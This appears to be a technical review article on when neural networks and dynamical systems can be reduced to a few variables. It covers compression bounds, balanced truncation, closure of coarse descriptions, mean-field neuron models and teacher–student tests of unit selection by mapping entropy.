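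The theorem also excludes the many networks that use ReLU, which has a kink at zero and therefore no Taylor series there. It covers plain layered networks but not attention. The proof requires choosing the units by searching every possible subset, so Wang and colleagues used a faster approximate method in practice.

The constant K also depends on the network, so the theorem's "width-independent" limit applies to each network separately. Suppose a series of smooth networks imitates a function with a kink with smaller and smaller error ε, while their incoming weights stay bounded. Wang and colleagues show that the outgoing weights must then grow exponentially in 1/ε. To reduce such a network without adding more than ε of error, k has to grow in proportion to 1/ε, and D grows at least as fast as (1/ε)ᵈ, so no single width is enough for every network in the series.

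### Two other bounds

An earlier theorem, from *A Universal Compression Theory for Lottery Ticket Hypothesis and Neural Scaling Laws* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), relies on the freedom to reorder a layer's units. It treats each unit as a point whose m coordinates are its incoming and outgoing weights. When many points lie close together, a few of them can replace the whole cluster if each counts for more than one unit. The replacement preserves the cluster's moments up to order k, meaning the averages of the coordinates, of the products of two coordinates, and so on. This requires at most (m + k)!/(m!·k!) points.

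Repeating this step can reduce n units to a number proportional to (log(n/ε))ᵐ with an error of at most ε. If a method has to work for every smooth function that does not depend on the order of the units, it can improve on this number by at most a constant factor. This limit does not apply to the 2026 theorem, because the theorem preserves only the particular sums that a layer computes.

The 2025 theorem has the advantage of also covering training. In one test, a network with 10,000 hidden units and its 1,000-unit replacement had almost the same error throughout training, while a random selection of 1,000 units did not match the full network's error. The theorem assumes that the trained network depends smoothly on its initial weights, which the paper acknowledges may not always hold.

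The main weakness of the 2025 theorem is that m can be large. A unit between two layers of 1,024 units has 2,048 weights, so matching moments up to order two can take about 2.1 million points. For a network with two inputs, matching derivatives up to order two takes only six units. The theorem is therefore useful mainly for networks with one hidden layer and few inputs and outputs.

Rauchwerger, Jegelka and Levie (2026), in *Neural Networks With Dense Computational Graphs Are Not Universal Approximators*, proved a bound that does apply to ReLU. It covers networks where no weight exceeds a fixed size and each unit averages its inputs instead of adding them up, so that no small group of units can dominate. Their proof uses the weak regularity lemma, by which one can sort the nodes of any dense graph into a limited number of groups and approximate the connections by the average strength between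 each pair of groups. The number of groups depends on the error allowed and not on the size of the graph.

The resulting width is likewise independent of the original width, but it is enormous. For example, a network with one hidden layer, one output, inputs between 0 and 1 and no weight above 4 always has an output between −3 and 3. Even for an error of 1, a sixth of that range, the formula contains 2 to the power of 2,097,152, a number with more than 600,000 digits.

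Rauchwerger and colleagues also considered keeping a random sample of the units, but objected that a sample which works for one input may fail for another, so perhaps no sample works for all. This seems too pessimistic for a bounded range of inputs. The output of such a network changes slowly with its input, so a sample only has to work at every point of a sufficiently fine grid. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of random samples, shows that some large enough sample does. For the network just described, with 784 inputs, about 17,400 units are enough. The enormous figure is therefore a result of the method of proof, and we can probably infer little about the networks from it.

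### Balanced truncation for linear systems

For linear systems that run over time, engineers have a standard method for deciding what to drop. Such a system follows the equations

h(t+1) = A·h(t) + B·x(t)

y(t) = C·h(t)

where x(t) is the input at step t, h(t) is a list of numbers called the state, y(t) is the output, and A, B and C are fixed matrices. The method, balanced truncation, applies if the system is stable, meaning that the state dies away when the input stops.

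It begins with two matrices. The controllability Gramian measures how strongly inputs reach each part of the state, and the observability Gramian measures how strongly each part reaches the output:

P = BBᵀ + A·BBᵀ·Aᵀ + A²·BBᵀ·(Aᵀ)² + …

Q = CᵀC + Aᵀ·CᵀC·A + (Aᵀ)²·CᵀC·A² + …

A change of coordinates then makes P and Q equal and diagonal. Each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones, and its diagonal entry, called its Hankel singular value, measures its importance. The method keeps the coordinates with the largest values and deletes the rest. The number of values above zero is the size of the smallest state that reproduces the outputs exactly, much like the rank of a tanh network.

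Choosing which states to remove requires both Gramians. Suppose two separate states, each with its own input and output, lose half their value at every step. The first has an input weight of 10 and an output weight of 0.001, while both weights are 1 for the second. For equal inputs the first state is ten times as active, but its Hankel singular value is about 0.013, compared with 1.33 for the second. Ranking the states by activity would therefore remove the second, even though it has the larger effect on the output.

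The output error is at most twice the sum of the deleted Hankel singular values, times the size of the input, where the size of a sequence is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the singular values are 5, 1, 0.01 and 0.002, keeping two coordinates gives an error of at most 2 × (0.01 + 0.002) = 0.024 for an input of size 1. Keeping only one raises the bound to 2.024, so it is natural to keep two.

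This method applies directly to state-space models, which process long sequences and contain a linear system of this kind in each layer, with nonlinear functions in between. *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models* (Chahine, Rus and colleagues, 2025) applies balanced truncation several times early in training and then lets training continue. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, this reduced the state from 384 numbers to about 93. Accuracy was 85.7%, compared with 86.5% for the full model and 81.8% for a model trained with the smaller state from the start.

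They also tested whether the ranking mattered. On a handwritten-digit task, they cut the state from 256 numbers to 32 by deleting the coordinates with the smallest values, those with the largest values, or a random selection. Deleting the smallest did little harm. Deleting the largest caused damage that the remaining 90% of training could not repair, and random deletion fell in between. On some other tasks, the method brought no gain because the size of the state hardly affected accuracy.

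How easily a system can be truncated depends partly on how it was trained. Schwerdtner, Berman and Peherstorfer (2025), in *Hankel Singular Value Regularization for Highly Compressible State Space Models*, found that the Hankel singular values of normally trained layers fall off slowly, so deleting coordinates after training reduces accuracy. They penalised the sum of these values during training and report that this made layers up to ten times more compressible while keeping accuracy high.

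These studies measure accuracy. Chahine and colleagues also keep training the model after each cut, so their final model is not a reduction of any fixed original. The error bound covers only the linear system inside a layer, and the nonlinear functions that follow may amplify the error.

Balanced truncation doesn't carry over to nonlinear networks in general, for two reasons. First, a change in the state of a linear system has the same effect whatever the input, so the same P and Q apply to every input. In a nonlinear network, a ReLU unit may be off for one input, passing nothing on, and decisive for another. Second, applying an activation function to a mixture of units differs from mixing their activations, as the earlier ReLU example with inputs of 3 and −1 showed, so the equations for the mixtures still involve all the original units.

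Even state-space models have this problem when they are selective, meaning that their matrices change with the input. Chahine and colleagues suggest averaging the matrices over many inputs and truncating the averaged system. The bound then applies to the averaged system, and the error for a particular input could exceed it.

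## Theory of when a few averages predict the whole network

Equations for mixtures of nonlinear units usually still involve all the original units. In some networks, though, a few mixtures or averages follow equations that involve only themselves, a property called closure. The two-route test checks for closure in networks that change in steps. In a network that changes continuously, closure means that the current values of these mixtures or averages determine their rates of change.

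### Equal values must have equal rates

Let x be the network's full state, which may be its activations or, during training, its weights. The state changes according to ẋ = F(x), where the dot marks a rate of change. We keep a shorter list of quantities computed from x, written z = π(x).

These quantities, z, are closed if and only if all fine states with the same z give z the same rate of change. The shared rates then define a rule ż = G(z), which gives the correct z at every later time. If two fine states have the same z but change it at different rates, knowing z is not enough to predict how it will change.

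Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training*, prove this for smooth systems and show how closure can fail in a network with only two weights, a and w. The output is u = aw and the target is 2. Training follows the gradient of the squared error ½(u − 2)² downhill, so

ȧ = (2 − u)w

ẇ = (2 − u)a

and the output changes at the rate

u̇ = (2 − u)(a² + w²)

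The weights (1, 1) and (2, ½) both give an output of 1. But the output starts to rise at a rate of a² + w², which is 2 for the first pair and 4.25 for the second. After a quarter of a unit of time, the outputs are about 1.46 and 1.69. Both networks end up at 2, but the output alone doesn't determine how quickly they get there.

We can repair this by also keeping K = a² + w², because its rate of change is K̇ = 4u(2 − u). The pair (u, K) is closed, but it has as many numbers as the network has weights. Wang and colleagues also show that K² − 4u² stays constant during training. Anyone who works out this constant, c, from the initial weights can predict the rest with one equation:

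u̇ = (2 − u)·√(c + 4u²)

Here c is 0 for the first network and about 14.06 for the second. So one changing quantity is enough to describe any single run, but we still need two numbers to start it.

Besides being closed, a useful reduction needs to have few quantities and a readout for whatever one wants to know. Closure alone guarantees neither. The full state is always closed but has as many quantities as the original network, and a constant is closed but can't be used to predict anything except its own value.

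The condition covers every fine state, including those the network never reaches by itself. A closed description therefore also predicts what happens after someone sets the activations to unusual values and lets the network run. It may not predict what happens when someone holds a unit at a fixed value, because that changes F.

### Self-contained levels in systems with chance

If the network's dynamics are partly random, states with the same retained values must give the same probabilities for the next retained values. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) developed this version of closure in *Software in the natural world*, by analogy with software. When a program computes c = a + b, the result depends only on a and b, whatever the state of individual electrons in the transistors.

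A coarse description has informational closure if its own past predicts its future as well as the complete fine past does. It has causal closure if its past preserves every distinction in the fine past that matters for its future. *Emergence* (2025) explains informational closure as being able to predict the large scale without knowing the small one, and causal closure as being able to control the large scale. Rosas and colleagues proved that the two kinds of closure are equivalent.

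One example is a gas of n molecules in two connected chambers. At each step, we pick a molecule at random and move it to the other chamber with probability q. If z molecules are in the first chamber, z falls by one with probability qz/n and rises by one with probability q(n − z)/n. These probabilities depend only on z, not on which molecules are in the chamber, so z is closed. For 40 molecules, we can track 41 possible values of z instead of about 1.1 trillion arrangements.

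This works because every arrangement with the same z has the same total probability of moving to each other value of z, a property called strong lumpability. It is closely related to the exact lumpability that Ressi and colleagues used to merge units.

This kind of closure is weaker than the condition on rates because it allows predictions to use past values. In the two-weight network, the output's current value isn't enough to predict its future, but a short stretch of its history is, because one can work out a² + w² from how fast the output is changing.

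The claim about control also holds only if the fine description includes everything relevant. If something is missing, the coarse description may predict well when nobody interferes and still fail under intervention. This is a serious problem for recordings from brains, but less so for artificial networks, where researchers can read every activation.

Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that closure alone admits trivial levels. If one part of a system is pure noise, that part is closed, although it computes nothing. They therefore add computational closure. For each level they build the simplest machine that reproduces its behaviour, and a coarse level is computationally closed if its machine is a simplified version of the fine level's machine. Causal closure guarantees computational closure for any coarse description of the current state, but a level can be computationally closed without being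 causally closed. The machine for pure noise has only one state, which shows that this level is trivial.

Closure is hard to find by checking every way of grouping a network's states, because the number of groupings grows so quickly. There are 52 ways to sort five states into groups and 115,975 ways to sort ten, and a network of only ten on-off units has 1,024 states. In practice, one needs to use the equations to narrow down which quantities to try.

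### A recurrent network that obeys one equation

In some recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves, the weights provide this hint. Consider N units that follow

ẋᵢ = −xᵢ + tanh(Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ)

where Σⱼ means a sum over all units. Each activation moves towards the tanh of the unit's total input. Suppose the weight matrix has rank one, so that every weight is a product, wᵢⱼ = mᵢnⱼ/N. The total input to unit i is then mᵢ times a number that is the same for all units:

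κ = (1/N)·Σⱼ nⱼxⱼ

The equation for each unit becomes ẋᵢ = −xᵢ + tanh(mᵢκ). If we multiply it by nᵢ/N and add up over all units, we get

κ̇ = −κ + (1/N)·Σⱼ nⱼ·tanh(mⱼκ)

The right-hand side contains κ and fixed weights but no individual activations, so κ is closed and one equation replaces N.

For a small example, take four units with m = (1, 1, −1, −1) and n = (3, 3, −3, −3). All weights are then 0.75 or −0.75. The first two units contribute 3·tanh κ each. The last two contribute −3·tanh(−κ) each, which is the same because tanh is odd. The sum is 12·tanh κ, and dividing by four gives

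κ̇ = −κ + 3·tanh κ

The rate κ̇ is zero at κ = 0 and near κ = ±2.98. Close to zero, tanh κ is about κ, so κ̇ is about 2κ and κ moves away from zero. The other two values are stable. The network therefore settles into one of two states and stays there, which lets it store one bit.

We can check closure on two states. The activations (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.25, 0.25, −0.25, −0.25) both give κ = 0.75, and κ rises at a rate of about 1.16 for both.

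The single equation also predicts the effect of some interventions. In the upper stable state, the activations are about 0.995, 0.995, −0.995 and −0.995. Reversing the sign of one activation and then letting the network run makes κ drop to 1.49 and return to 2.98. Reversing three makes κ drop to −1.49, and the network moves to the other stable state. But if the first unit is held at zero, the equation becomes κ̇ = −κ + 2.25·tanh κ, and the upper stable value falls to about 2.19. Predicting this requires that unit's values of m and n, which no longer appear in the equation with 3·tanh κ.

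The form of the network matters too. A common alternative applies tanh before the weights, so that ẋᵢ = −xᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ·tanh(xⱼ). The natural coarse variable for the same four units is then the average of mᵢxᵢ. This average is 1 in both of the states (1, 1, −1, −1) and (2, 0, −2, 0), but it changes at a rate of 1.28 in the first and 0.45 in the second, so its value alone does not determine its rate of change. However, the network's feedback pushes the state only along m, so differences in other directions decay as e⁻ᵗ. Once those differences are negligible, the average follows the same single equation as before.

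Thibeault, Allard and Desrosiers (2022), in *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems*, proved the general result for networks of the first form. If the weight matrix has rank r and all units decay at the same rate, r quantities obey a closed set of equations, even if the units have different activation functions.

However, tracking fewer quantities doesn't always shorten the description. The linear network of 5,000 units reduced to a rule with 36 weights, but in a nonlinear rank-one network with 1,000 different units, the single equation for κ still contains a sum of 1,000 tanh terms. The sum in the example reduced to one term only because the units were so alike.

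### What falling singular values guarantee

Few weight matrices have exactly low rank, but many are close to one that does. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, and its singular values measure how large each of these is. Keeping the n largest parts gives the best approximation of rank n. (These are not the Hankel singular values used in balanced truncation.)

The stable rank is one way to count the parts of a matrix that matter. It is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. A matrix with singular values 10, 3, 1 and 1 has rank 4 but a stable rank of only 1.11.

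Thibeault and colleagues computed such measures for 679 real networks, including brain, molecular, ecological and social networks. The singular values usually fell quickly, and the stable rank was generally below 10% of the number of nodes. The ordinary rank was often close to the number of nodes, so reducing the networks exactly to a few quantities would usually be impossible.

Other measures of effective rank gave larger values than the stable rank. Thibeault and colleagues warn that these values are often a considerable fraction of the network's size and that assuming low rank without checking can oversimplify a system. The survey also provides little information about trained artificial networks. Thibeault and colleagues mention indications that learning lowers the effective rank of such networks but leave the question to later work.

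How well does a network with rapidly falling singular values reduce? Thibeault and colleagues derive a bound for keeping n quantities, which are projections of the state onto the n leading directions of the weight matrix. In slightly simplified notation,

√n·E(x) ≤ A(x) + σₙ₊₁·B(x)·‖x‖

E(x) is the error in the predicted rates of change at state x, σₙ₊₁ is the largest singular value left out, B(x) measures how strongly the units respond to their total inputs, and ‖x‖ is the size of the state. The term A(x) comes from the units' own dynamics and disappears if all units decay at the same rate. Otherwise, it can remain large even if the singular values left out are tiny.

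The bound also concerns rates of change at a single moment, and small errors in these can decide where the network ends up. Suppose κ in the four-unit example starts at 0.001, and the reduced model leaves out a term that pushes κ down at a constant rate of 0.01. The reduced model predicts that κ will rise to 2.98. In the original network, the downward push is stronger than the initial upward rate of 0.002, so κ falls and settles close to −2.98. The reduced model predicts the wrong outcome here even though it approximates the weights well.

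Thibeault and colleagues tested the method on four networks:

| Network | Nodes | What they simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts in a high school | 327 | spread of an infection |
| Neurons of the worm *C. elegans* | 297 | average neural activity |
| Human gut microbiome | 838 | growth of microbial populations |
| Trained recurrent network | 669 | repeating cycle of activity |

The error in the rates fell as Thibeault and colleagues kept more quantities, though for the microbes it fell more slowly than the singular values did. The reduced epidemic model correctly predicted the infection rate at which an outbreak begins, and keeping more quantities improved its predictions for higher infection rates. The reduced worm model reproduced hysteresis, meaning that the activity depends on whether the connections have been getting stronger or weaker. In the trained network, the cycle approached the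 original as the number of quantities approached the rank. But they had first shrunk this network's singular values to show that the reduction becomes exact, so this result did not test the reduction on the network as trained.

Reduced models of this kind can also be complicated. In the epidemic model, nodes interact in pairs, but the retained quantities also interact three at a time. With 50 quantities, these three-way interactions alone have 125,000 coefficients, more than the 106,929 entries in the original weight matrix.

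Still, low rank is less fragile than exact symmetry. Identical nodes in a symmetric network can share one equation with no error, but Li, Wu and Tu note in *Compressing Complexity* (2026) that one misplaced connection can break the symmetry of a large group. If we change one weight in the four-unit network by 0.01, its rank rises to two, but the new singular value is at most 0.01, while the first stays close to 3.

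### From Wilson and Cowan to an exact average

If a rank-one network has very many units whose values of m and n follow a known distribution, we can replace the sum in its equation with an average over that distribution. This is an example of mean-field reduction, which describes a large population by a few averages. Neuroscientists have used it for over 50 years.

Hugh Wilson and Jack Cowan published the best-known model in 1972. It describes brain tissue by the average activity E of its excitatory neurons and the average activity I of its inhibitory ones. In a simplified form, the equations are

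τ₁Ė = −E + S₁(aE − bI + P)

τ₂İ = −I + S₂(cE − dI + Q)

The constants τ₁ and τ₂ set how fast each population responds, a to d are the connection strengths, and P and Q are outside inputs. S₁ and S₂ are S-shaped curves that turn a population's input into activity.

These equations would be exact if all units in each population were identical and received the same input, once the units had the same activations. Real neurons differ from one another and receive different inputs. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe, 2026) calls the model phenomenological because modellers choose the curves and connection strengths rather than deriving them from a particular circuit of neurons. The model can produce oscillations and several stable states, but its parameters correspond only indirectly to properties of cells.

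Montbrió, Pazó and Roxin (2015), in *Macroscopic description for networks of spiking neurons*, derived a model that is exact for a particular kind of neuron. These neurons communicate by brief pulses called spikes. The voltage of neuron j follows

V̇ⱼ = Vⱼ² + ηⱼ + Jr + I(t)

where ηⱼ is the neuron's own constant input, r is the population's firing rate, J is the strength of the connections, and I(t) is an outside input shared by all. (This I is unrelated to the inhibitory activity above.) The squared term can drive the voltage to infinity in a finite time. The neuron then fires a spike and starts again from minus infinity.

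With infinitely many neurons, the fine state is a distribution of voltages for each value of η. Montbrió and colleagues look for solutions where each distribution is Lorentzian, a heavy-tailed, bell-shaped curve fully specified by its centre and half-width. These solutions satisfy the equations exactly.

The centre of the curve is the mean voltage, and the half-width gives the firing rate. At very high voltages, the density of neurons is the half-width divided by πV², while their speed is close to V². Multiplying the two gives the rate at which neurons reach infinite voltage, which is the half-width divided by π.

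This still leaves two numbers for every value of η. If the values of η also have a Lorentzian distribution, with centre η̄ and half-width Δ, a standard result about complex numbers allows one to replace the average over all neurons by a single value. Only two equations remain:

ṙ = Δ/π + 2rv

v̇ = v² + η̄ + Jr + I(t) − π²r²

Here v is the mean voltage of the population. A closed description needs both v and the firing rate r, because the same firing rate can rise or fall depending on v. If Δ = 1 and r = 0.5, the firing rate rises at a rate of 1.32 when v is 1 but falls at 0.68 when v is −1.

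This helps explain a weakness of traditional firing-rate models. A model with one equation for a single population can't oscillate. But when a real population suddenly receives more input, many neurons may fire, recover and fire again together. The two-equation model reproduces these damped oscillations. *Firing rate equations require a spike synchrony mechanism* (2017) applies the same argument to fast oscillations in networks of inhibitory neurons.

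The theory is exact only if there are infinitely many neurons, every neuron connects to every other with the same strength, and spikes take effect immediately. Each neuron's own input must also stay fixed, and both these inputs and the voltages must have Lorentzian distributions. In 2015, theory and simulations strongly suggested that voltages with other starting distributions converge to a Lorentzian one, but nobody had proved this for these neurons.

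### Tests against simulated neurons

Montbrió and colleagues compared the two equations with a simulation of 10,000 neurons. With J = 15, η̄ = −5 and Δ = 1, the equations have two stable firing rates, about 0.08 and 1.03. The population started at the lower rate. An extra input of 3 then switched it to high activity, and the equations predicted the damped oscillations that followed. When the extra input ended, both the equations and the simulated neurons settled at the higher of the two stable rates. The equations also matched the simulated population's repeated bursts when the input rose and fell slowly.

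With a faster rhythm and different parameters, the equations predicted chaos, and the simulated neurons showed a similar irregular pattern. Montbrió and colleagues then started the equations from the simulated population's firing rate and mean voltage. The equations' predictions were close to the simulation at first but soon diverged from it. In the chaotic state, small differences grow by a factor of about 2.7 every 5.5 units of time, so the slight error from having 10,000 neurons instead of infinitely many eventually matters. The reduced model still predicts the kind of behaviour, but it can't predict the course of activity for long.

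They also relaxed some assumptions. Uniform and Gaussian distributions of the neurons' inputs led to very similar behaviour. Agreement was only qualitative when the neurons were identical and each received its own random noise.

These simulations test the mathematics on the neurons it was designed for, so they don't show that real neurons behave the same way. Bossard and colleagues stress that "exact" here means exact for a specified infinite network. They add that the standard equations don't automatically cover finite networks or synapses whose effect depends on the receiving neuron's voltage. Montbrió and colleagues argue that the Lorentzian approach extends to such synapses, but each extension needs its own equations. Comparing the theory with brain recordings would also require a model of the measurement, because methods such as fMRI combine and filter the activity of many cells.

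Other reductions start with more realistic neurons and accept some approximation. Galtier and Touboul (*Macroscopic equations governing noisy spiking neuronal populations*, 2013) derived simple firing-rate equations for several standard neuron models, including the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which describes the currents through a cell's membrane. Their main assumption was that synapses are linear. They report that the equations accurately reproduced simulations of large networks.

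### How averages break down

Averages are least reliable in small populations. If each unit is independently on or off with equal probability, the fraction that is on typically differs from one half by 0.05 in a population of 100 and by 0.005 in a population of 10,000. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of units.

Even weak correlations prevent it from shrinking further. If every pair of units has correlation c, and s is the standard deviation of a single unit, the variance of the average is

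s²·((1 − c)/N + c)

As N grows, the first term shrinks toward zero but the second remains. With a correlation of only 0.01, the average of 10,000 units fluctuates about as much as that of 100 independent units, and adding more units barely reduces the fluctuations.

Differences between units cause another problem. If half of a population receives an input of 0 and the other half an input of 4, the average input is 2. A unit with this input would have an activation of tanh(2), or 0.96, but the true average activation is 0.50. Using a separate average for each half corrects this. In a trained network, however, almost every unit may have different weights, so grouping similar units could require nearly as many averages as there are units.

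Some mean-field models track fluctuations as well as averages. One widely used model, by Sami El Boustani and Alain Destexhe, has an equation for how much the activities of finite populations vary together. While re-deriving it, Bossard and colleagues found an error of the same type as in the example with inputs 0 and 4. The original equation calculates the size of random jumps at the average activity, when it should average their size over all likely activities. The missing term is as large as others that the equation keeps.

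Bossard and colleagues checked their correction against exact solutions of the underlying random process. The correction changes the predicted size of the fluctuations and the conditions under which they stay stable, but the equation for the average keeps its form. Whole-brain models that use only the averages are therefore unaffected, though they don't describe how the fluctuations evolve. The researchers also warn that a match between a model's large-scale activity and a brain's doesn't identify a unique molecular cause.

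### Fifteen averages for a network in training

The output of the two-weight network was not closed during training until we added a² + w². Wang and colleagues found that a much larger ReLU network needs averages of the same kind. It has one input x and m hidden units, and computes

f(x) = (1/m)·Σᵢ aᵢ·ReLU(wᵢx + bᵢ)

so it has 3m parameters. Each unit is either on or off at each training input. Wang and colleagues group together units that are on at the same training inputs. While these patterns stay fixed, training changes the parameters of every unit in a group according to

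ȧ = pw + qb

ẇ = pa

ḃ = qa

The numbers p and q are the same for all units in the group and depend only on the network's current errors at the training inputs.

The product aw now changes at the rate p(a² + w²) + q·wb. To predict the average of aw, we therefore also need the averages of a² + w² and wb. Their rates in turn involve the averages of aw and ab, and the rate for ab adds a² + b². No further quantities appear. Each group needs five averages (in each case, a sum over the group divided by m):

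aw, ab, a² + w², a² + b², wb

The first two determine the group's contribution to the output, so they determine the errors, and hence p and q. The averages for all the groups together therefore form a closed system.

Wang and colleagues tested this on a network with 240 hidden units and three training inputs, −1, 0 and 1. The units formed three groups, so 15 averages could replace 720 parameters. The researchers calculated the course of training once from the parameters and once from the averages, and the outputs at the training inputs differed by about 10⁻¹³. An approximation that kept the outputs' sensitivity to the weights fixed at its initial value became steadily worse, because this sensitivity changed during training. That approximation is useful for very wide networks in which changes to the weights hardly affect the sensitivity.

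The test covered a short stretch of training in which no unit switched on or off at a training input. When a unit switches, it moves to another group along with its own values of a, w and b. The averages don't contain these individual values, and in general they can't predict when a unit will switch. This may be a severe restriction in longer training runs.

The saving also depends on having few training inputs. For 100 different inputs on a line, there are up to 199 on/off patterns in which a unit is on for at least one input. At five averages per pattern, these would need up to 995 averages, more than the network's 720 parameters. A group with a single unit needs five averages to replace three parameters. I therefore read the result as a proof that exact closure is possible in a nonlinear network during training, but not yet as a practical way to compress that process.

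A few averages can predict a ReLU network because the parameters within a group follow linear equations. Wang and colleagues extend this to other activation functions made of straight pieces, sometimes with eight averages per group, but they don't claim that a few averages are enough for smooth functions like GELU. With tanh, another smooth function, if a network with one training input computes the average of a·tanh(w), the rate of change of that average depends on the averages of tanh²(w) and a²·(1 − tanh²(w))². The rates of change of those averages depend on further averages, and the list keeps growing, so researchers have to cut it off somewhere and accept an error.

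Wang and colleagues also studied how width affects the averages. The equations for the averages are the same at every width, and only the starting values depend on the random initial parameters. They trained networks with 60 to 1,920 hidden units, using 36 random starts for each width, and compared them with the prediction for an infinitely wide network. The errors shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of the width, as they do for an average of independent units. Because the equations are closed, the 15 averages are exact for each particular network, and when the network is wide they can be predicted without knowing its initial weights.

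However, the 15 averages give the outputs only at the three training inputs. Two networks can have the same 15 averages and still give different outputs at x = 0.5. Reconstructing the whole function takes far more information. A ReLU network of this kind computes a function made of straight lines joined at kinks, and each hidden unit generally adds one kink. The kink's position and the change of slope there can vary independently, so m units provide 2m independent numbers.

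From this, Wang and colleagues prove that a smooth description needs at least 2m quantities to recover the whole function exactly for every network in such a family. With 240 units, that is 480 quantities, or two thirds of the 720 parameters. The remaining third corresponds to the freedom to rescale a ReLU unit's weights without changing its effect. The theorem does not rule out a much smaller description that is only approximately right, or one that works for a particular trained network whose kinks follow a simple pattern.

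## Experiments on networks whose correct reduction is known

If a method finds no short description of a trained network, the network may not have one, or the method may have missed it. Tests on networks with a known short description help tell these cases apart.

Teacher–student networks are a common design. A small network with fixed weights, the teacher, labels random inputs, and a larger network, the student, learns to reproduce the labels. The student then has more units than it needs, and the teacher is a smaller network that does the same job. (In distillation, the student is the smaller network.)

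### Choosing units by mapping entropy

*Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations* (Mele, Castagna and colleagues, 2026) used teacher–student networks to test a method for choosing which hidden units to keep. The method uses only the hidden activations, not the output or the correct answers.

Each activation counts as + or − according to its sign, so every input produces a pattern φ of signs. Let p(φ) be the fraction of inputs that produce this pattern. If we keep only some of the units, patterns that differ only in the discarded units become indistinguishable. The best guess at their separate frequencies is then to add them up and divide the total equally, which gives p̄(φ). The mapping entropy measures how far this guess is from the truth:

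S = Σ p(φ)·log(p(φ)/p̄(φ))

It is zero if the guess is right for every pattern. For a given number of units, the method keeps the selection with the lowest S.

Suppose a layer has three units, A, B and C, and B is an exact copy of A. Only four patterns occur, with these frequencies:

| Pattern (A, B, C) | True frequency | Guess from A and C | Guess from A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| + + + | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
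| + + − | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| − − + | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| − − − | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.25 |

Keeping A and C gives S = 0, and so does keeping B and C. Keeping A and B gives about 0.11. The method therefore drops one of the copies, A or B, and it doesn't matter which.

The result is quite different if B is only nearly a copy of A. Suppose A and B disagree on 2% of inputs, C is independent of both, and + and − are equally common for every unit. The four patterns in which A and B agree have a frequency of 0.245 each, and the other four have 0.005 each. The guess from A and C is 0.125 for every pattern, so S is about 0.60. The guess from A and B is exactly right, so S is 0. The method therefore keeps both near-copies and removes C, even if the output depends heavily on C. S is low when the kept units show which patterns are rare, and here the rare patterns are those where A and B disagree.

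These examples spread the frequencies only over patterns that occur. *Low-resolution descriptions of model neural activity reveal hidden features* (Aldrigo, Menichetti and Potestio, 2024) states this rule in an earlier application to Hopfield networks, recurrent networks that store memories as stable patterns.

### Recovering the teacher

Mele and colleagues tested a teacher with two hidden units and a student with ten, then a teacher with five and a student with 25. They first constructed the students by hand, assigning five student units to each teacher unit. Each student unit's incoming weights were a mixture of its teacher unit's weights and a random perpendicular direction:

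student = √(1 − η²)·teacher + η·random

The mismatch η is 0 for exact copies and 1 if nothing of the teacher remains. A selection is balanced if it contains the same number of units from each teacher unit's group.

With exact copies, the method recovered the teacher. The best selection of two units contained one from each group, as did the best selection of five. But these selections probably scored only slightly better than others. The teacher units' signs are independent and evenly split, so all patterns that occur are about equally frequent, and under the rule above even two copies of the same unit give an S close to zero. The correct selection is then better only because frequencies in a finite sample are never exactly equal.

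Mele and colleagues then trained students in the ordinary way. The error fell by several orders of magnitude and the mismatch dropped to about 0.04, but the smallest balanced selection now contained 4 of the 10 units in the small student and 15 of the 25 in the large one. The selections from the constructed students were the same sizes at a similar mismatch. At a mismatch of 0.1, the best pair from the small student was two copies of the same teacher unit, so the other teacher unit was missing.

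The second three-unit example suggests why. With a mismatch of 0.04, two copies of the same teacher unit have opposite signs on about 1.8% of inputs, close to the 2% assumed in that example.

Mele and colleagues regard the extra units as a measure of how much variety remains in the hidden layer, and they note that mapping entropy does not test whether a selection computes the same function as the teacher. The extra units are mostly unnecessary for preserving the output. In a constructed student with a mismatch of 0.04, we could keep one unit from each group and raise its outgoing weight to compensate. The mean squared difference from the full student's output would be less than 0.2% of the output's variance. So a reduction to the teacher's size can approximate the student very closely, but minimising mapping entropy doesn't find it.

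### Two halves that each suffice

In the same study's second task, which has no teacher, a network with 50 inputs and 30 hidden units learns to sort random patterns into two classes. A nonlinear version of a Gaussian process generates the patterns. Their values stay similar over about 7.5 neighbouring positions in one class and about two in the other.

During training, the hidden layer splits into two groups of fifteen units. The localised units have weights concentrated on a few inputs, while the oscillatory units have weights that alternate in sign across the whole input. Mele and colleagues found that either group alone separates the two classes.

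Which half has the lower mapping entropy, S, changes during training. After 100 passes through the training data, S was about 0.26 for the localised half and 0.31 for the oscillatory half. The two were about equal after 200 passes, and after 1,000 S had risen to about 0.38 for the localised half but had hardly changed for the oscillatory half. After 1,000 passes, the best selections of fewer than about six units were mostly localised, while those of ten or more were almost entirely oscillatory. Selections that mixed the two kinds rarely did best.

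Mele and colleagues also measured the reduced networks' classification accuracy. With 8 or 12 units, the selected subsets were more accurate than typical random subsets of the same size at every stage of training. The advantage shrank at 15 and 18 units and disappeared at 22. On a second task, telling handwritten ones from sevens at shifted positions, selections of about 3 to 12 units from a layer of 30 did clearly better than most random ones. Some random subsets did about as well, and Mele and colleagues did not compare their selections with methods that use the correct answers, such as pruning by each unit's effect on the error.

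On the Gaussian-process task, these results depend on re-fitting one number, the output bias. The full network classifies an input by whether its output is above or below zero. Localised units have negative biases and oscillatory units have positive ones, so removing units shifts all the outputs up or down. With the original output bias, nearly every input in one class ends up on the wrong side of zero, and accuracy falls to about 50%, which is chance, even though the selected units still carry the information needed to tell the classes apart.

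### How many correct reductions are there?

When the copies are exact, the small student has 25 equally good pairs of units, and the large one has 3,125 equally good sets of five. The choice hardly matters, because they all produce the same reduced network.

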